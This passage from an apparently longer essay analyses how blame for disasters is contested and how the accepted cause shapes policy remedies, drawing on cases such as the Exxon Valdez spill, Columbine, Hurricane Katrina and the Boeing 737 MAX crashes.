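Saying that the cause lay inside the system leaves open whom to blame. *From 'Normal Incidents' to Political Crises* (Brändström and Kuipers, 2003) examines how political actors settle that question, based on whether people see the event as a violation of core public values, whether they treat it as an operational incident or a symptom of a lasting problem, and who they think should answer for it. As Resodihardjo explains the argument, people tend to blame a person or organisation at the operational level when they see an incident, and look to strategists and politicians when they see a symptom.

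If a train derails because its driver passed a red signal after eleven hours at work, the railway company can call it the driver's error, since he should have reported that he was too tired to drive. The drivers' union can call it the organisation's failure, because the company drew up the roster. The opposition can call it a failure of policy if the ministry had relaxed the limit on working hours. All three may agree on every fact but differ over how far back to trace the cause, and each blames someone other than itself.

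One of Brändström and Kuipers's cases is Sweden's hunt for foreign submarines. In August 1994 the national news agency reported that some "probable submarines" had probably been minks. This could be treated as a technical mistake by the people listening to underwater sounds. But Prime Minister Carl Bildt had written to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, about the intrusions, so his opponents could treat it as a political mistake. About two weeks before a general election, the opposition leader, Ingvar Carlsson, called Bildt's mink hunt embarrassing. He also showed the letter to the advisory council on foreign affairs, knowing it would leak.

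Their other case is the fall of Srebrenica in 1995, when Dutch soldiers serving with the United Nations failed to protect Bosnian Muslims from massacre. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2002, after an inquiry. Prime Minister Wim Kok said he wanted to take on responsibility visibly for the sake of the victims and survivors, but insisted that taking on responsibility was different from being responsible. This resembles Gusfield's distinction between political and causal responsibility.

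The evidence is mixed on which level of the hierarchy usually gets the blame. Kuipers and Brändström's later review, *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, reports Maurizio Catino's conclusion that scientists favour organisational explanations of accidents, but that in practice these often lose to explanations that blame an individual. It also reports that blame, once it starts to shift, seems to move up the hierarchy. Both could be true if people blame the operator first and the minister only if the dispute continues. Investigators may unintentionally encourage individual blame, since any finding of human error gives lawyers somebody to sue.

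### Who lost office and which policies changed?

*Crisis Exploitation* draws on fifteen case studies to suggest why some leaders fall and others do not. *Conclusions*, published a year earlier by the same three authors, tabulates fourteen cases that show the variety most clearly. It grades the effect on policy from fine-tuning, which adjusts existing measures, through reform to a paradigm shift, which changes the basic aims. The table below sorts these fourteen cases by whether the crisis damaged leaders and whether it led to at least some reform.

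| | Reform or paradigm shift | Fine-tuning or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders damaged | Madrid bombings; Sweden's response to the 2004 tsunami; the Dutroux child abduction and murder case in Belgium; Hurricane Katrina; contaminated water in Walkerton, Canada | Dioxin in Belgian food; loss of the space shuttle Challenger |
| Leaders unharmed or strengthened | September 11 attacks; Norway's response to the tsunami | Elbe floods in Germany; Finland's response to the tsunami; loss of the space shuttle Columbia; seizure of the West German embassy in Stockholm; collapse of a hall in Israel |

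Five of the seven crises that damaged leaders also brought reform, compared with two of the other seven. This is only weak evidence that an account which blames leaders also changes policy, because a split at least this uneven would turn up more than a quarter of the time even if the two outcomes were unrelated. The September 11 attacks, an exception, produced some of the largest policy changes among the 14 crises and strengthened the president, because he could present an outside enemy as a reason for reorganising the government.

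The tsunami is the closest thing to a controlled comparison because it killed tourists from three Nordic countries. In Sweden, the prime minister and foreign minister tried clumsily to deflect blame for a slow response, and their reputations suffered. Their Norwegian counterparts admitted errors and escaped serious damage, as did the Finnish prime minister. This suggests that admitting errors can be safer than deflecting blame. However, Sweden lost far more citizens than either neighbour, so its government would probably have faced harsher questions whatever it said.

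Election timing also affects how fiercely the accounts compete, although it does not determine the winner. Elections followed both the Madrid bombings and the Elbe floods. The Spanish governing party lost, but the German chancellor's coalition won, helped by the floods. Kuipers and Brändström also mention the make-up of a governing coalition as a factor. A large policy change after a disaster may have been proposed earlier and depended on a change of government, as in Spain, which withdrew its troops from Iraq because the winning opposition party had promised to do so before the attack.

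Leaders can often influence the choice of inquiry. In the fifteen cases, governments tried to keep inquiries out of parliament, where opponents could run them, and most managed to appoint expert committees or senior lawyers instead. Kuipers and Brändström note that these committees still criticised the governments strongly. But the committees concentrated on regulation, management and culture, and were less likely to end political careers. This does not prove that expert inquiries save ministers, because a minister too weak to prevent a parliamentary inquiry may already be too weak to survive. An inquiry's report does not ensure reform either. After the Israeli hall collapsed, a commission urged major restructuring, but policy did not change.

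Boin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2009 article that the case studies came before the theory, so the cases cannot test it. They also say that systematic comparison is impossible because the cases come from a collection whose contributors each used their own framework. Cases like these can show that a factor was present when a leader fell, but not how often leaders survived with the same factor present. All the cases also concern events that had already become crises. *From crisis to reform?* cites later research that found disasters rarely change disaster policy.

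### How leaders avoid blame

The accused usually have an incentive to play down their responsibility. In 1986 the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. A disaster strengthens that motive because almost everyone is worse off and ministers may have no gains to advertise.

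Christopher Hood, another political scientist, distinguished defences officials prepare before an event from those they use afterwards. Beforehand, a minister can hand the railway to a separate agency so that the agency takes the blame for a derailment. Officials can also bind themselves to a fixed policy and later say that they followed the rules. After the derailment, they have to rely mostly on argument. Hood and colleagues found that officials often use what he called a staged retreat: they deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and admit both only when nothing else has worked.

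None of these defences is reliable. Separating an agency from a minister's department gives him someone to blame, but the agency then has little reason to be loyal to him and may tell reporters that he cut its budget. Kuipers and Brändström cite research suggesting that independent agencies are more likely to blame a distant minister than they were when they belonged to a department.

A review of earlier research on how organisations respond to accusations found that denial was the most common strategy and the least effective. Denial may look less effective than it is, because a denial that works at once can stop an event from becoming a scandal, and researchers who study scandals will then never see it. The accusations that organisations have to keep denying are also probably the better-founded ones. Still, a denial that later proves false is dangerous. Kuipers and 't Hart found that blame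 escalates in the media when there is no credible explanation, or when reporters discover that somebody withheld something. People who survive a fight over blame are often weakened. In one long-run study, most calls for a minister to resign did not lead directly to a resignation, but only 30% of the ministers who faced such calls completed their term.

### Stone's conditions for a successful story

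Stone argued that a causal story is more likely to succeed if its proponents are visible, hold prominent positions and have access to the media. A story also does better if it fits widely and deeply held values, if it captures the national mood, and if its remedy would not radically redistribute power or wealth. She considered the courts and science especially important because people regard them as neutral judges of cause.

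The last condition helps explain why blaming disasters on an individual's error remains such a persistent account. Retraining or dismissing one train driver costs little, while rebuilding the railway takes money from something else. The condition also helps explain Ralph Nader's success against the car makers, since his remedy left them in business and passed much of the cost to car buyers.

These conditions are more useful for comparing stories in advance than for explaining afterwards why one won. Saying that the winning story fitted the national mood explains little, because its victory is usually the best evidence of the mood. Boin and 't Hart's explanation has a similar problem. They say that a frame's success depends on its quality, its match with the context, the skill of the people presenting it and its reception by audiences, but a good reception is close to what we mean by success.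 They concede that it is hard to predict which frame will succeed. Access to the media, the cost of the remedy and the existence of documents are easier to check before one story has won.

### When the accused is a company

Most of this research is about public officeholders. Even in the Belgian dioxin case, where the contamination came from animal feed sold by private firms, the table of outcomes lists what happened to ministers. A company faces the same questions about foresight and control, but its situation differs in several ways.

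Voters cannot remove a company or replace it with an opposition party. Its accusers are more likely to be victims, regulators, campaigners and competitors, and a court often decides the dispute. A minister may have to resign because something went wrong while he was in charge. In a negligence case against a company, however, it matters what the company knew, so an internal email about a cracked rail may do more harm than an angry speech. After an AI disaster, it will matter a great deal who holds such evidence.

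An admission is also more expensive for a company than for a government minister. On the twentieth anniversary of the Bhopal gas disaster in India, an activist posing as a spokesman for Dow Chemical, which had bought the company responsible, told the BBC that Dow would compensate the victims. Dow's shares fell until the BBC learned that he was an impostor. Investors evidently expected that taking responsibility would cost Dow money. The Norwegian ministers who admitted errors after the tsunami did not have to pay damages each time.

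Research on corporate reputation suggests that companies can reduce blame through honesty and repair. Kuipers and Brändström report that companies attract less blame if they disclose a failure themselves, and that correcting the fault is the most successful response overall. IKEA's generous response to horsemeat in its meatballs in 2013 is an often cited example. Timothy Coombs, who studies crisis communication, adds that people blame a company more if it has a bad record or seems to have acted intentionally. American law gives companies another reason to prefer repairs to apologies. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, but they can use a company's own statements against it.

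Much of the corporate research is about whether a brand recovers, but customers may forgive a company while legislators are still drafting a law about it. Companies do benefit from delay. Accident investigators usually finish within a year or two, but lawsuits can go on for decades, by which time the ministers may have left office and some of the victims may have died.

The government is also now a party to the dispute. A minister who can blame a railway company has a stronger defence than one who runs the trains himself, but the company can reply that his inspectors approved its rosters. The minister has an advantage because his government will probably appoint the inquiry. Resodihardjo warns that an inquiry's terms of reference can exclude some aspects and actors. If the government asks only why the company's driver was tired, the inquiry may never examine who relaxed the limit on his hours.

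## Does the accepted cause decide the remedy?

An inquiry that blames a derailment on a tired driver will probably recommend remedies aimed at drivers, such as fatigue tests or dismissal for hiding fatigue. Many scholars expect remedies to follow from causes like this. *Beyond Deservingness* (Guetzkow 2010), a study of how Congress debated poverty, draws on earlier research to argue that the accepted diagnosis limits which solutions seem reasonable. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook *Establishing Causality* goes further and calls the link between a problem and its cause the key to finding a solution, but it also complains that many policies are like a band-aid on a broken arm. If so many remedies miss the cause, something else must also influence which ones are chosen.

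### From cause to instrument

Stone's theory suggests an argument in three steps:

1. The accepted account of a disaster names someone who could have prevented it.
2. The government makes that party the target of its policy.
3. The choice of target narrows the choice of policy instrument, meaning the tool a government uses, such as a fine, a licence or a design standard.

If all of this is true, whoever wins the argument about cause also largely chooses the remedy. The table lists the remedies each account would support.

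| Accepted cause | Whom the policy addresses | Remedies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The victims, and people who may be next | Relief, insurance | Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965. Congress paid for relief and in 1968 set up federal flood insurance. |
| Negligence | Those who failed to take care | Training, liability | A commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009 after its captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning. Congress required airline co-pilots to have much more flying experience, and victims' families sued the airline. |
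| Intent | The culprit and possible imitators | Punishment | In 1982 somebody put cyanide in Tylenol painkiller capsules and killed seven people. Congress made tampering with such products a federal crime. |
| System failure | An organisation, or several that work together | Redesign, reorganisation | After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress reorganised the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). |

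Each pairing of cause and remedy rests on an assumption about how people behave. Relief and insurance make sense if nobody could have acted differently and the loss can only be shared. Training helps people who would take care if they knew how, and liability works on people who would take care if carelessness cost them money. Punishment makes sense if the culprit, or a future one, weighs the consequences. Reorganisation makes sense if new staff in the same jobs would make the same mistakes.

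### Blamed parties and regulated parties

An account of a disaster's cause can support a policy without naming anyone who could have prevented the harm. Nobody could have stopped Hurricane Betsy, so Congress focused its policy on the victims.

Even when there is a culprit, the government may regulate someone else. The police never established who poisoned the Tylenol capsules. Within about six weeks of the deaths, the Food and Drug Administration ordered makers of non-prescription medicines to use packaging that would show tampering. Most people saw the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, as another victim. But drug makers could stop the next poisoner more cheaply than the police could, and the industry preferred one national rule to separate city rules. In Gusfield's terms, the poisoner had causal responsibility and the manufacturers took on political responsibility.

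FEMA is a more troubling example, because Congress moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that little about the attacks called for this. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, given the scale of the event, and poor intelligence or weak immigration controls better explained why nobody had stopped the hijackers. Yet the FBI and the CIA, which could do most to prevent an attack, stayed outside the new department. FEMA had less political power and could not mobilise enough supporters to keep it out.

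Birkland concedes that the move might have seemed logical as a kind of civil defence. Still, a weaker agency lost its independence, while the agencies the attacks most discredited kept theirs.

### Solutions that wait for a problem

The argument also assumes that people settle the cause before they look for a remedy. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, doubted that organisations usually work this way. They based their model on studies of universities, where goals are often unclear and people drift in and out of decisions. In the model, problems, solutions and participants arrive more or less independently, and people dump the problems and solutions into whatever decision is open, as if into a garbage can. A computer, for example, can solve a payroll problem, but it is also "an answer actively looking for a question", because somebody has a computer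 to sell.

Kingdon borrowed the idea for his account of government. In passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he writes that people develop solutions partly out of self-interest, such as a wish to keep their jobs or enlarge their units. They then spend years "softening up" other specialists with papers, speeches and draft bills. Kingdon also describes how supporters of urban mass transit promoted the same trains and buses first as an answer to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to the energy crisis.

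Disasters give such proposals an opening. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act about six weeks after September 11, but the commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after them. Birkland notes that the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions, which made it easier to prosecute terrorism, for years. Changes to aviation security also went well beyond the weaknesses the hijackers had exploited. The hijackers had carried small weapons through checkpoints and broken into cockpits, and Congress did address screening and cockpit doors. But others used the opportunity to promote better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport staff. Warnement quotes Roger Cobb and David Primo's finding that none of the aviation issues was new, although the speed and scale of the changes often were.

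The accepted cause may influence the choice of remedy even if the remedy was proposed before the disaster, since there are usually many proposals available and the cause may determine which of them is seriously considered. Advocates may also choose whichever account of the cause suits a proposal they already have. Either process would make the remedy fit the cause, so a good fit is weak evidence of which came first. Better evidence is whether the same people proposed the same remedy before the disaster, and what they said it was for at the time.

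Guetzkow's own evidence has this difficulty. He read fifteen congressional hearings from 1964–68 and 1981–96. In the 1960s, policymakers blamed poverty on a lack of opportunity that had broken down poor urban communities, and they responded with community action programmes and the Job Corps training scheme. By the 1990s they blamed the breakdown of the family, which they thought welfare encouraged, and in 1996 they put time limits on benefits. The remedies fit the causes well in both periods. But people testify at hearings to support or oppose a policy, and would probably describe a cause that suited their position whether they had settled on the cause or the position first. American politics had also moved to the right by the later period, and Guetzkow did not try to separate the effect of that shift from that of ideas about poverty.

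### One cause, several instruments

Guetzkow also shows why agreement on the cause does not settle the remedy. Legislators may agree that people are poor because they do not work, but disagree about how the poor will respond to a policy. Those who think welfare recipients want jobs will tend to let them keep some of their benefits while their wages are low. Those who think recipients are lazy will prefer a time limit on benefits.

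Another of his examples has a similar gap. He writes that if people accept that drivers and passengers die in crashes because cars lack safety features, requiring manufacturers to fit seat belts makes more sense than improving driver training. So does offering manufacturers a tax break to do so. Both remedies follow from blaming the car, but the first costs manufacturers money and the second pays them.

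Most harms also have more than one real cause. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, use infant mortality as an example. To reduce it, a government could pay for the health care of high-risk pregnant women, restrict carcinogens, or make it a crime to drink or take drugs during pregnancy. Officials could defend any of these as a way to save infants, but the first would help pregnant women and the last could send them to prison.

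### Who gets help and who gets punished

Schneider and Ingram explain such choices by arguing that politicians consider who would bear the burden. Their four categories of group differ in power and public reputation. *Advantaged* groups, such as business, scientists and the elderly, have both power and a good reputation. *Contenders*, such as big unions and the rich, have power but a poor reputation. *Dependents*, such as children, are well liked but weak, and *deviants*, such as criminals, are neither powerful nor liked.

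Politicians gain most by helping advantaged groups and punishing deviants, since few voters will object to either. The theory therefore predicts that they will use different policy tools for different groups. When politicians have to burden an advantaged group, they will prefer to offer it rewards or trust it to regulate itself. If that fails, they may set standards or charge fees for harmful conduct such as pollution, without treating the group as wrongdoers. They will use force and punishment on deviants, even when something else would work better. Officials will often offer dependents advice or symbolic gestures, which cost less than direct help.

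Suppose two warehouse fires each start because someone carelessly stacked chemicals near a heater. One warehouse belongs to the town's largest employer and the other to street traders the neighbours have complained about for years. The cause is negligence in both cases. On this theory, the employer would get a visit from a safety adviser and perhaps a grant for better storage, while the traders would have their stock confiscated.

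A disaster can move a group from one category to another. Ford was presumably an advantaged company in the early 1970s, but after the publicity about burned customers it probably looked more like a contender. Schneider and Ingram expect contenders to face heavier burdens when public attention rises, so a causal story can affect the remedy indirectly by making a respected company look greedy. An AI laboratory would start with two of the labels that Schneider and Ingram listed as advantaged, business and scientists, though opinion of technology companies may have changed since 1993.

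The 1993 article was mostly theory with illustrations, and it acknowledged that nobody had yet studied how elected officials see these groups. *Social Construction and Policy Design*, a review, counted 111 empirical applications of the theory between 1993 and 2013, which shows that scholars find it useful but not necessarily that its predictions are right. In *Social Construction (Continued)*, an exchange with Ingram and Schneider, Robert Lieberman called the theory circular. If we infer from a law's harsh treatment of a group that the public despises the group, we cannot then use the public's contempt to explain the law. Ingram and Schneider replied that reputations shape policies, which in turn affect how citizens see themselves and take part in politics. That may well be true, but a researcher would still have to measure what a group's reputation was before the policy changed, for example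 through surveys or old press coverage.

### Acting early, or for show

Legislators also act for reasons other than the cause. After the Columbine High School shooting in 1999, people blamed the availability of guns, violent music and video games, lax parenting, distant communities and a lack of money for prevention. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found much the same range of explanations in the news media and in Congress. But the laws Congress passed mostly provided harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security and other programmes to reduce violence. Birkland attributes this largely to the limits on what Congress can do. The Constitution makes it difficult to restrict entertainment, and local governments run most schools. The penalties fit an account based on intent, though both gunmen had killed themselves, and a prison sentence is unlikely to deter someone who plans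 to die.

Some laws are mostly for show. Schneider and Ingram expect this especially of laws aimed at contenders, groups that are powerful but unpopular, because politicians want to look tough on them without provoking retaliation. These laws tend to be complex and vague, and leave the difficult choices to lower-level agencies. An example would be a law that required railway companies to "manage fatigue responsibly" but set no maximum hours and paid for no inspectors.

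We shouldn't assume that most legislation after disasters is like this. Modern studies have found that when government attention to an issue rises, serious change is likely to follow. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, therefore reject political scientists' older view that officials gave a lot of attention to issues on which they meant to do nothing. But a serious change need not address the cause. Creating the Department of Homeland Security was one of the largest reorganisations of the US government in decades, yet moving FEMA into it had little to do with how the September 11 hijackers succeeded.

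### Learning the wrong lesson

Birkland therefore thinks we should ask whether governments changed anything after a disaster and whether they learned the right lessons from it. He argues that after September 11 the federal government put terrorism ahead of the natural disasters that communities face more often. It also moved FEMA's disaster preparedness work to another part of the new Department of Homeland Security. For a time, a formula gave every state the same amount of certain preparedness funds, which benefited small cities more than New York or Washington. Senators from every state could vote for this formula, even though no account of the attacks could justify it.

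Hurricane Katrina then showed how badly prepared the country was. In 2006 Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA and, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, let the agency move resources before a storm instead of waiting for a request. It is hard to say how much the earlier reorganisation contributed to the failure. Birkland acknowledges that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s, and that the agency's decline had begun before September 11.

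Presidents like to provide relief because it is popular, but it often helps people rebuild in the same dangerous places. After Katrina, some owners in Biloxi, Mississippi, sold their damaged properties to casinos and developers of luxury flats. The new buildings were somewhat stronger, but they would put more people near the water in the next hurricane. Calling the storm an accident was as consistent with stricter building codes and limits on coastal development as it was with relief, but builders and estate agents would have opposed those measures.

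The rule that followed the Buffalo plane crash fit the accepted cause but not the facts. A 2010 law led to a general minimum of 1,500 flying hours for airline co-pilots, with some exceptions. Both pilots on the plane that crashed had already flown more than that, so the rule would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit, though it may have made flying safer in other ways. Once people had accepted that the pilots were at fault, requiring more experience seemed sensible enough that Congress did not need a closer match to what had happened.

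We should be a little cautious about the phrase "correct lessons", since somebody has to decide which lessons are correct. Birkland, a specialist in emergency management, judges the reforms partly by their effect on that field. A specialist in counterterrorism might have accepted some damage to FEMA in exchange for a department that could respond to attacks.

### What the accepted cause rules out

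People who agree on a cause can still choose quite different remedies, and may have chosen them before the disaster. But an accepted cause does make some remedies very hard to defend. Officials have to explain their policies in public and, as Schneider and Ingram point out, they need a believable account of how a policy would achieve its goal. If everyone accepts that a ferry sank because its captain was drunk, the transport minister will find it hard to justify paying for a new fleet. A prosecutor would struggle to convict the captain if the accepted cause were a freak wave.

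The accepted cause probably limits the choice of remedy more when the remedy would burden someone able to fight it. A large company can hire engineers and lawyers to argue that a proposed rule would not have prevented the disaster, so the rule's supporters need an account of the cause that can withstand those arguments. Congress did not set general safety standards for new cars until reformers had persuaded many people that a car's design could kill its occupants. FEMA had no such defence, and terrorism suspects had few supporters in October 2001, so Congress could act against both on a much less precise account of what had gone wrong. Few people object to relief for flood victims, so it needs hardly any account of the cause.

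I think this is only a plausible pattern, since the cases here illustrate it but cannot confirm it. To test it, researchers could look for costly rules imposed on a powerful industry that was not to blame under the accepted account. The packaging rule after the Tylenol murders comes close, but the industry had reasons to want the rule.

Within those limits, several remedies remain possible. Suppose everyone agrees that the train derailed because the company's roster had exhausted the driver. The government could cap working hours, make the company compensate the victims, or require brakes that stop a train automatically at a red signal. A cap would mean paying for extra drivers every day, while compensation would cost the company nothing more until the next crash. Automatic brakes would also protect passengers when a driver missed a signal for another reason, such as looking at his phone.

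## What happened after earlier disasters with several possible culprits?

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required oil tankers to have double hulls, although much of the public argument had been about a captain who drank. Rather like automatic brakes on a train, a second hull limits the damage whatever caused the crew's mistake. The Columbine High School shooting of 1999 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 also left several parties to blame, but Congress responded to them very differently.

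Two of these disasters involved a large company. In a 2000 article, Thomas Birkland and Radhika Nath studied the different causal stories that firms and their critics tell after business disasters. A firm usually gains from a story that begins on the day of the accident, with the actions of someone on the bridge or in the cockpit, while its critics gain from one that begins years earlier, when managers decided what to build and how many people to employ. Both stories can be true, as they largely were in Alaska.

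### The *Exxon Valdez*

Just after midnight on March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound with about 1.26 million barrels of crude oil on board. Nobody was hurt, but eight cargo tanks ruptured and spilled about 258,000 barrels, a fifth of the cargo, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1990) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives an estimated death toll of 250,000 seabirds, 3,000 otters, 300 seals, 250 bald eagles and 22 killer whales. The authorities banned fishing in the oiled waters, and villages that lived on salmon and herring faced ruin.

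The captain, Joseph Hazelwood, was the obvious culprit. He had been drinking ashore that day and was not on the bridge when the ship struck. Exxon fired him within a week, and the state prosecuted him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Alaska Spill Probe Concludes* reported evidence from that May's federal hearing that Hazelwood had left the third mate, Gregory Cousins, in charge, knowing that Cousins was not certified to pilot those waters. The Coast Guard had let the ship leave its lane to avoid ice, but the ship went further than approved.

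Other people looked further back for causes. Environmental groups pointed out that the tanker had only a single hull. Alaskans accused the oil companies of being unprepared, because the consortium that ran the Valdez terminal had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours and took more than twice as long. *Details about the Accident*, published by the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council, traces the grounding to a "gradual degradation of oversight and safety practices" over the previous 12 years. It adds that those practices were meant to guard against the mistakes people inevitably make.

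Blaming the captain did not spare Exxon, because Exxon had chosen him. Hazelwood had been treated for a drinking problem, and fishermen and other plaintiffs argued that Exxon was at fault for leaving him in command when his managers knew he had started drinking again. In 1994 a jury ordered him to pay $5,000 in punitive damages and Exxon to pay $5 billion. The Supreme Court reduced Exxon's damages to about $500 million in 2008.

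The evidence on whether the captain was drunk never became conclusive. A test nearly eleven hours after the grounding still found alcohol in his blood, and experts worked backwards from the result to estimate that he had been far over the legal driving limit. But witnesses said he had not seemed drunk. An Alaska jury acquitted him of operating the ship while intoxicated and convicted him only of negligently discharging oil.

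The NTSB took 16 months to report on the Exxon Valdez spill, and it found several parties at fault. Oil & Gas Journal noted that the report offered no new explanation, except to emphasise that the crew was overworked. By then both chambers of Congress had passed oil-spill bills, and President George H. W. Bush signed the final version in August 1990, within weeks of the report. Legislators had heard much of the evidence while writing the law, but the board's finding on the cause came too late to shape most of it.

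| What the NTSB faulted | What the Oil Pollution Act did about it |
|---|---|
| A fatigued third mate failed to manoeuvre the ship | Limited tanker crews to 15 hours' work in any 24 and 36 in any 72 |
| The captain, impaired by alcohol, failed to provide a proper watch | Gave the Coast Guard access to records of drink-driving, and told senior officers to relieve a captain who was drunk |
| Exxon failed to provide a fit captain and a rested, sufficient crew | Raised the limits on what shipowners must pay after a spill |
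| The Coast Guard's traffic control system was ineffective | Ordered better coverage of Prince William Sound and made it compulsory for ships to take part in such systems |
| Pilot services were ineffective | Tightened pilotage rules and required two tugs to escort single-hulled tankers through the sound |

The close fit suggests that an account with many culprits can produce a law with many parts. Stone expected complex causes to work much like accidents, with nobody having to act. But here each culprit was an identifiable body with a specific job, so Congress could instruct each one.

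But the table leaves out the act's best-known provisions. The act required double hulls on new tankers, phased out older single-hulled ones by 2015, and required plans and money for cleaning up spills. These measures don't address the causes on the board's list, because the board was explaining why the ship hit the reef and the measures deal with what happens after a ship does. As with the second collision in road safety, people who disagreed about the captain's role could agree that ships would sometimes hit rocks. A double hull would probably have kept much of the oil, but not all of it, inside the *Exxon Valdez*.

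The act also settled a dispute that had stalled Congress for years, over whether federal law should override stricter state laws on liability for spills. The states won after the Alaska spill, though the dispute had nothing to do with why the ship ran aground. Another provision was plainly aimed at the Exxon Valdez. It banned from Prince William Sound any ship that had spilled more than a million gallons of oil since March 22, 1989, two days before the grounding.

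John Konrad, a ship's officer, argues in *Alaska Cruise Ship Incident Has Ties to Exxon Valdez Grounding* that the public demanded and got strict alcohol rules when it should have demanded strict rules on new mates and late-night watches in difficult waters. His criticism is unfair, because the law also limited working hours and required tugs. He may be right about what the public remembered, though, and his complaint about inexperienced mates is harder to answer, because limits on hours don't prevent a captain from handing the ship to someone who has never steered it in those waters.

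### Columbine

On April 20, 1999, two students at Columbine High School in Colorado killed twelve students and a teacher, and then themselves. They had planned the attack for over a year. They had nearly 100 homemade explosives, two shotguns, a rifle and a semi-automatic handgun, according to *Laws That Bit The Bullet* (Schildkraut and Hernandez, 2013), a review of what legislators did after school shootings. They had hoped their bombs would kill many more people, but the largest ones failed to go off.

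Nobody disputed who had done it or whether they meant to. In Stone's table the cause was intentional, but the culprits were dead, so people argued about who or what had made them killers and who had let them get guns. The next day, Gallup asked Americans about seven possible factors. Sixty per cent said that the availability of guns contributed a great deal to such shootings, 51% said the same of poor parenting, 49% of films, television and music, and 43% of social pressures on young people. The internet and copycat crimes encouraged by media coverage were each at 34%, and schools were at 11%. These percentages add up to 282, so the average respondent said that nearly three of the seven factors contributed a great deal.

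Politicians had more reason to choose among the possible causes. President Bill Clinton's administration described the problem as children's access to guns (Kerr, 2018, *Columbine School Shooting*). Gun-rights groups and many Republicans preferred to talk about parents, popular culture and the failure to enforce existing laws. Reporters liked a story about two bullied outcasts who took revenge. *The Hidden Legacy of Columbine*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, credits the journalist Dave Cullen with showing that the pair were not notably bullied and had not singled out any group of students.

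Investigators did establish how the killers got most of their guns. Robyn Anderson, an 18-year-old friend, bought the shotguns and the rifle for them at a gun show. One of the pair had written in a school paper that only licensed dealers had to run background checks, and they looked for private sellers because Anderson did not want to give her name. This was unusually direct evidence for the campaign to close what people called the gun show loophole.

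Opponents could still point out that Anderson was old enough to buy the guns and that a check would most likely have cleared her. Supporters could reply that having to give her name might have deterred her, but nobody can test that. The sawn-off shotguns were already illegal under a 1934 federal law, and no rule on gun shows would have affected the bombs. So even exact evidence of how the guns changed hands did not show that the proposed law would have stopped the attack.

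*Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety* (Lawrence and Birkland, 2004) compared how the news media and Congress defined the problem after the 1999 Columbine shooting, by analysing news content and congressional activity. Both concentrated on gun control, but they differed substantially on what else the shooting represented and how to address it. Lawrence and Birkland attribute this to institutional incentives. Reporters need stories that people will follow, and can write about violent films without proposing a solution. Members of Congress need bills that fall within federal power and can get through a committee. The gap widens, they found, when prominent politicians steer reporters towards a subject on which Congress is doing little. Clinton probably did this that June when he ordered a study of how the entertainment industry marketed violence to children.

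This difference between news coverage and Congress matters because researchers often use coverage to judge which causal story has won. Researchers who studied only the coverage would have missed much of what Congress was considering, and if they had studied only Congress, they would have missed what most people were hearing about. Neither approach would have explained why the subject that the news and Congress shared led to so little federal law.

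Attention to guns rose. The political scientists Haider-Markel and Joslyn (2001) point to an increase in the share of the public naming violence and guns as the most important issues. But opinion about gun policy barely changed. The Pew Research Center found in May 1999 that 65% of Americans thought controlling gun ownership was more important than protecting the right to own guns, and a year later 66% did.

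Congress had been ignoring bills on gun shows since May 1998, when a congressman introduced one to require better records of sales there. Members offered new bills within three weeks of the shooting, and the Senate voted for background checks at gun shows, with Vice President Al Gore breaking a tie. The House rejected a similar measure in June. The two chambers never agreed on a final bill, and attempts in 2001 and 2003 also failed.

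Most of the measures that did follow concerned schools. In *Media framing and policy change after Columbine* (2009), Birkland and Lawrence conclude that the shooting had a limited effect on policy and mainly sped up measures schools were already using. These measures fit an explanation that only 11% of Gallup's respondents had strongly endorsed. Schools could buy cameras and hire guards without a vote in the House of Representatives, and that probably mattered more than anyone's view of the cause. Colorado did adopt a measure that fit the gun explanation, because campaigners took it to the voters, who approved background checks at gun shows by a large majority in November 2000.

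In March 1998 two boys aged 11 and 13 killed four students and a teacher at a middle school in Jonesboro, Arkansas, and the public learned that the state could not try them as adults. According to Schildkraut and Hernandez, the legislature then allowed prosecutors to charge a child of any age with capital or first-degree murder, if the child understood the charges and the trial. The change corrected what had outraged people, and children accused of murder had no lobby to oppose it, but it is much less clear that it would deter an 11-year-old.

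Nearly two decades later, after a gunman attacked a high school in Parkland, Florida, gun-rights groups did best on Twitter with messages about officials who had failed to enforce existing laws, according to Aslett, in *What Was the Problem in Parkland?* Blaming the enforcers let these groups agree that somebody had failed while opposing any new restriction on guns. A company supervised by a government agency could blame the agency in the same way, and may well be partly right.

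### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAXs, and regulators around the world grounded the model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it in 2017 as the twelfth variant of an aircraft from the 1960s.

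The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in certain steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle at which the wing met the air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

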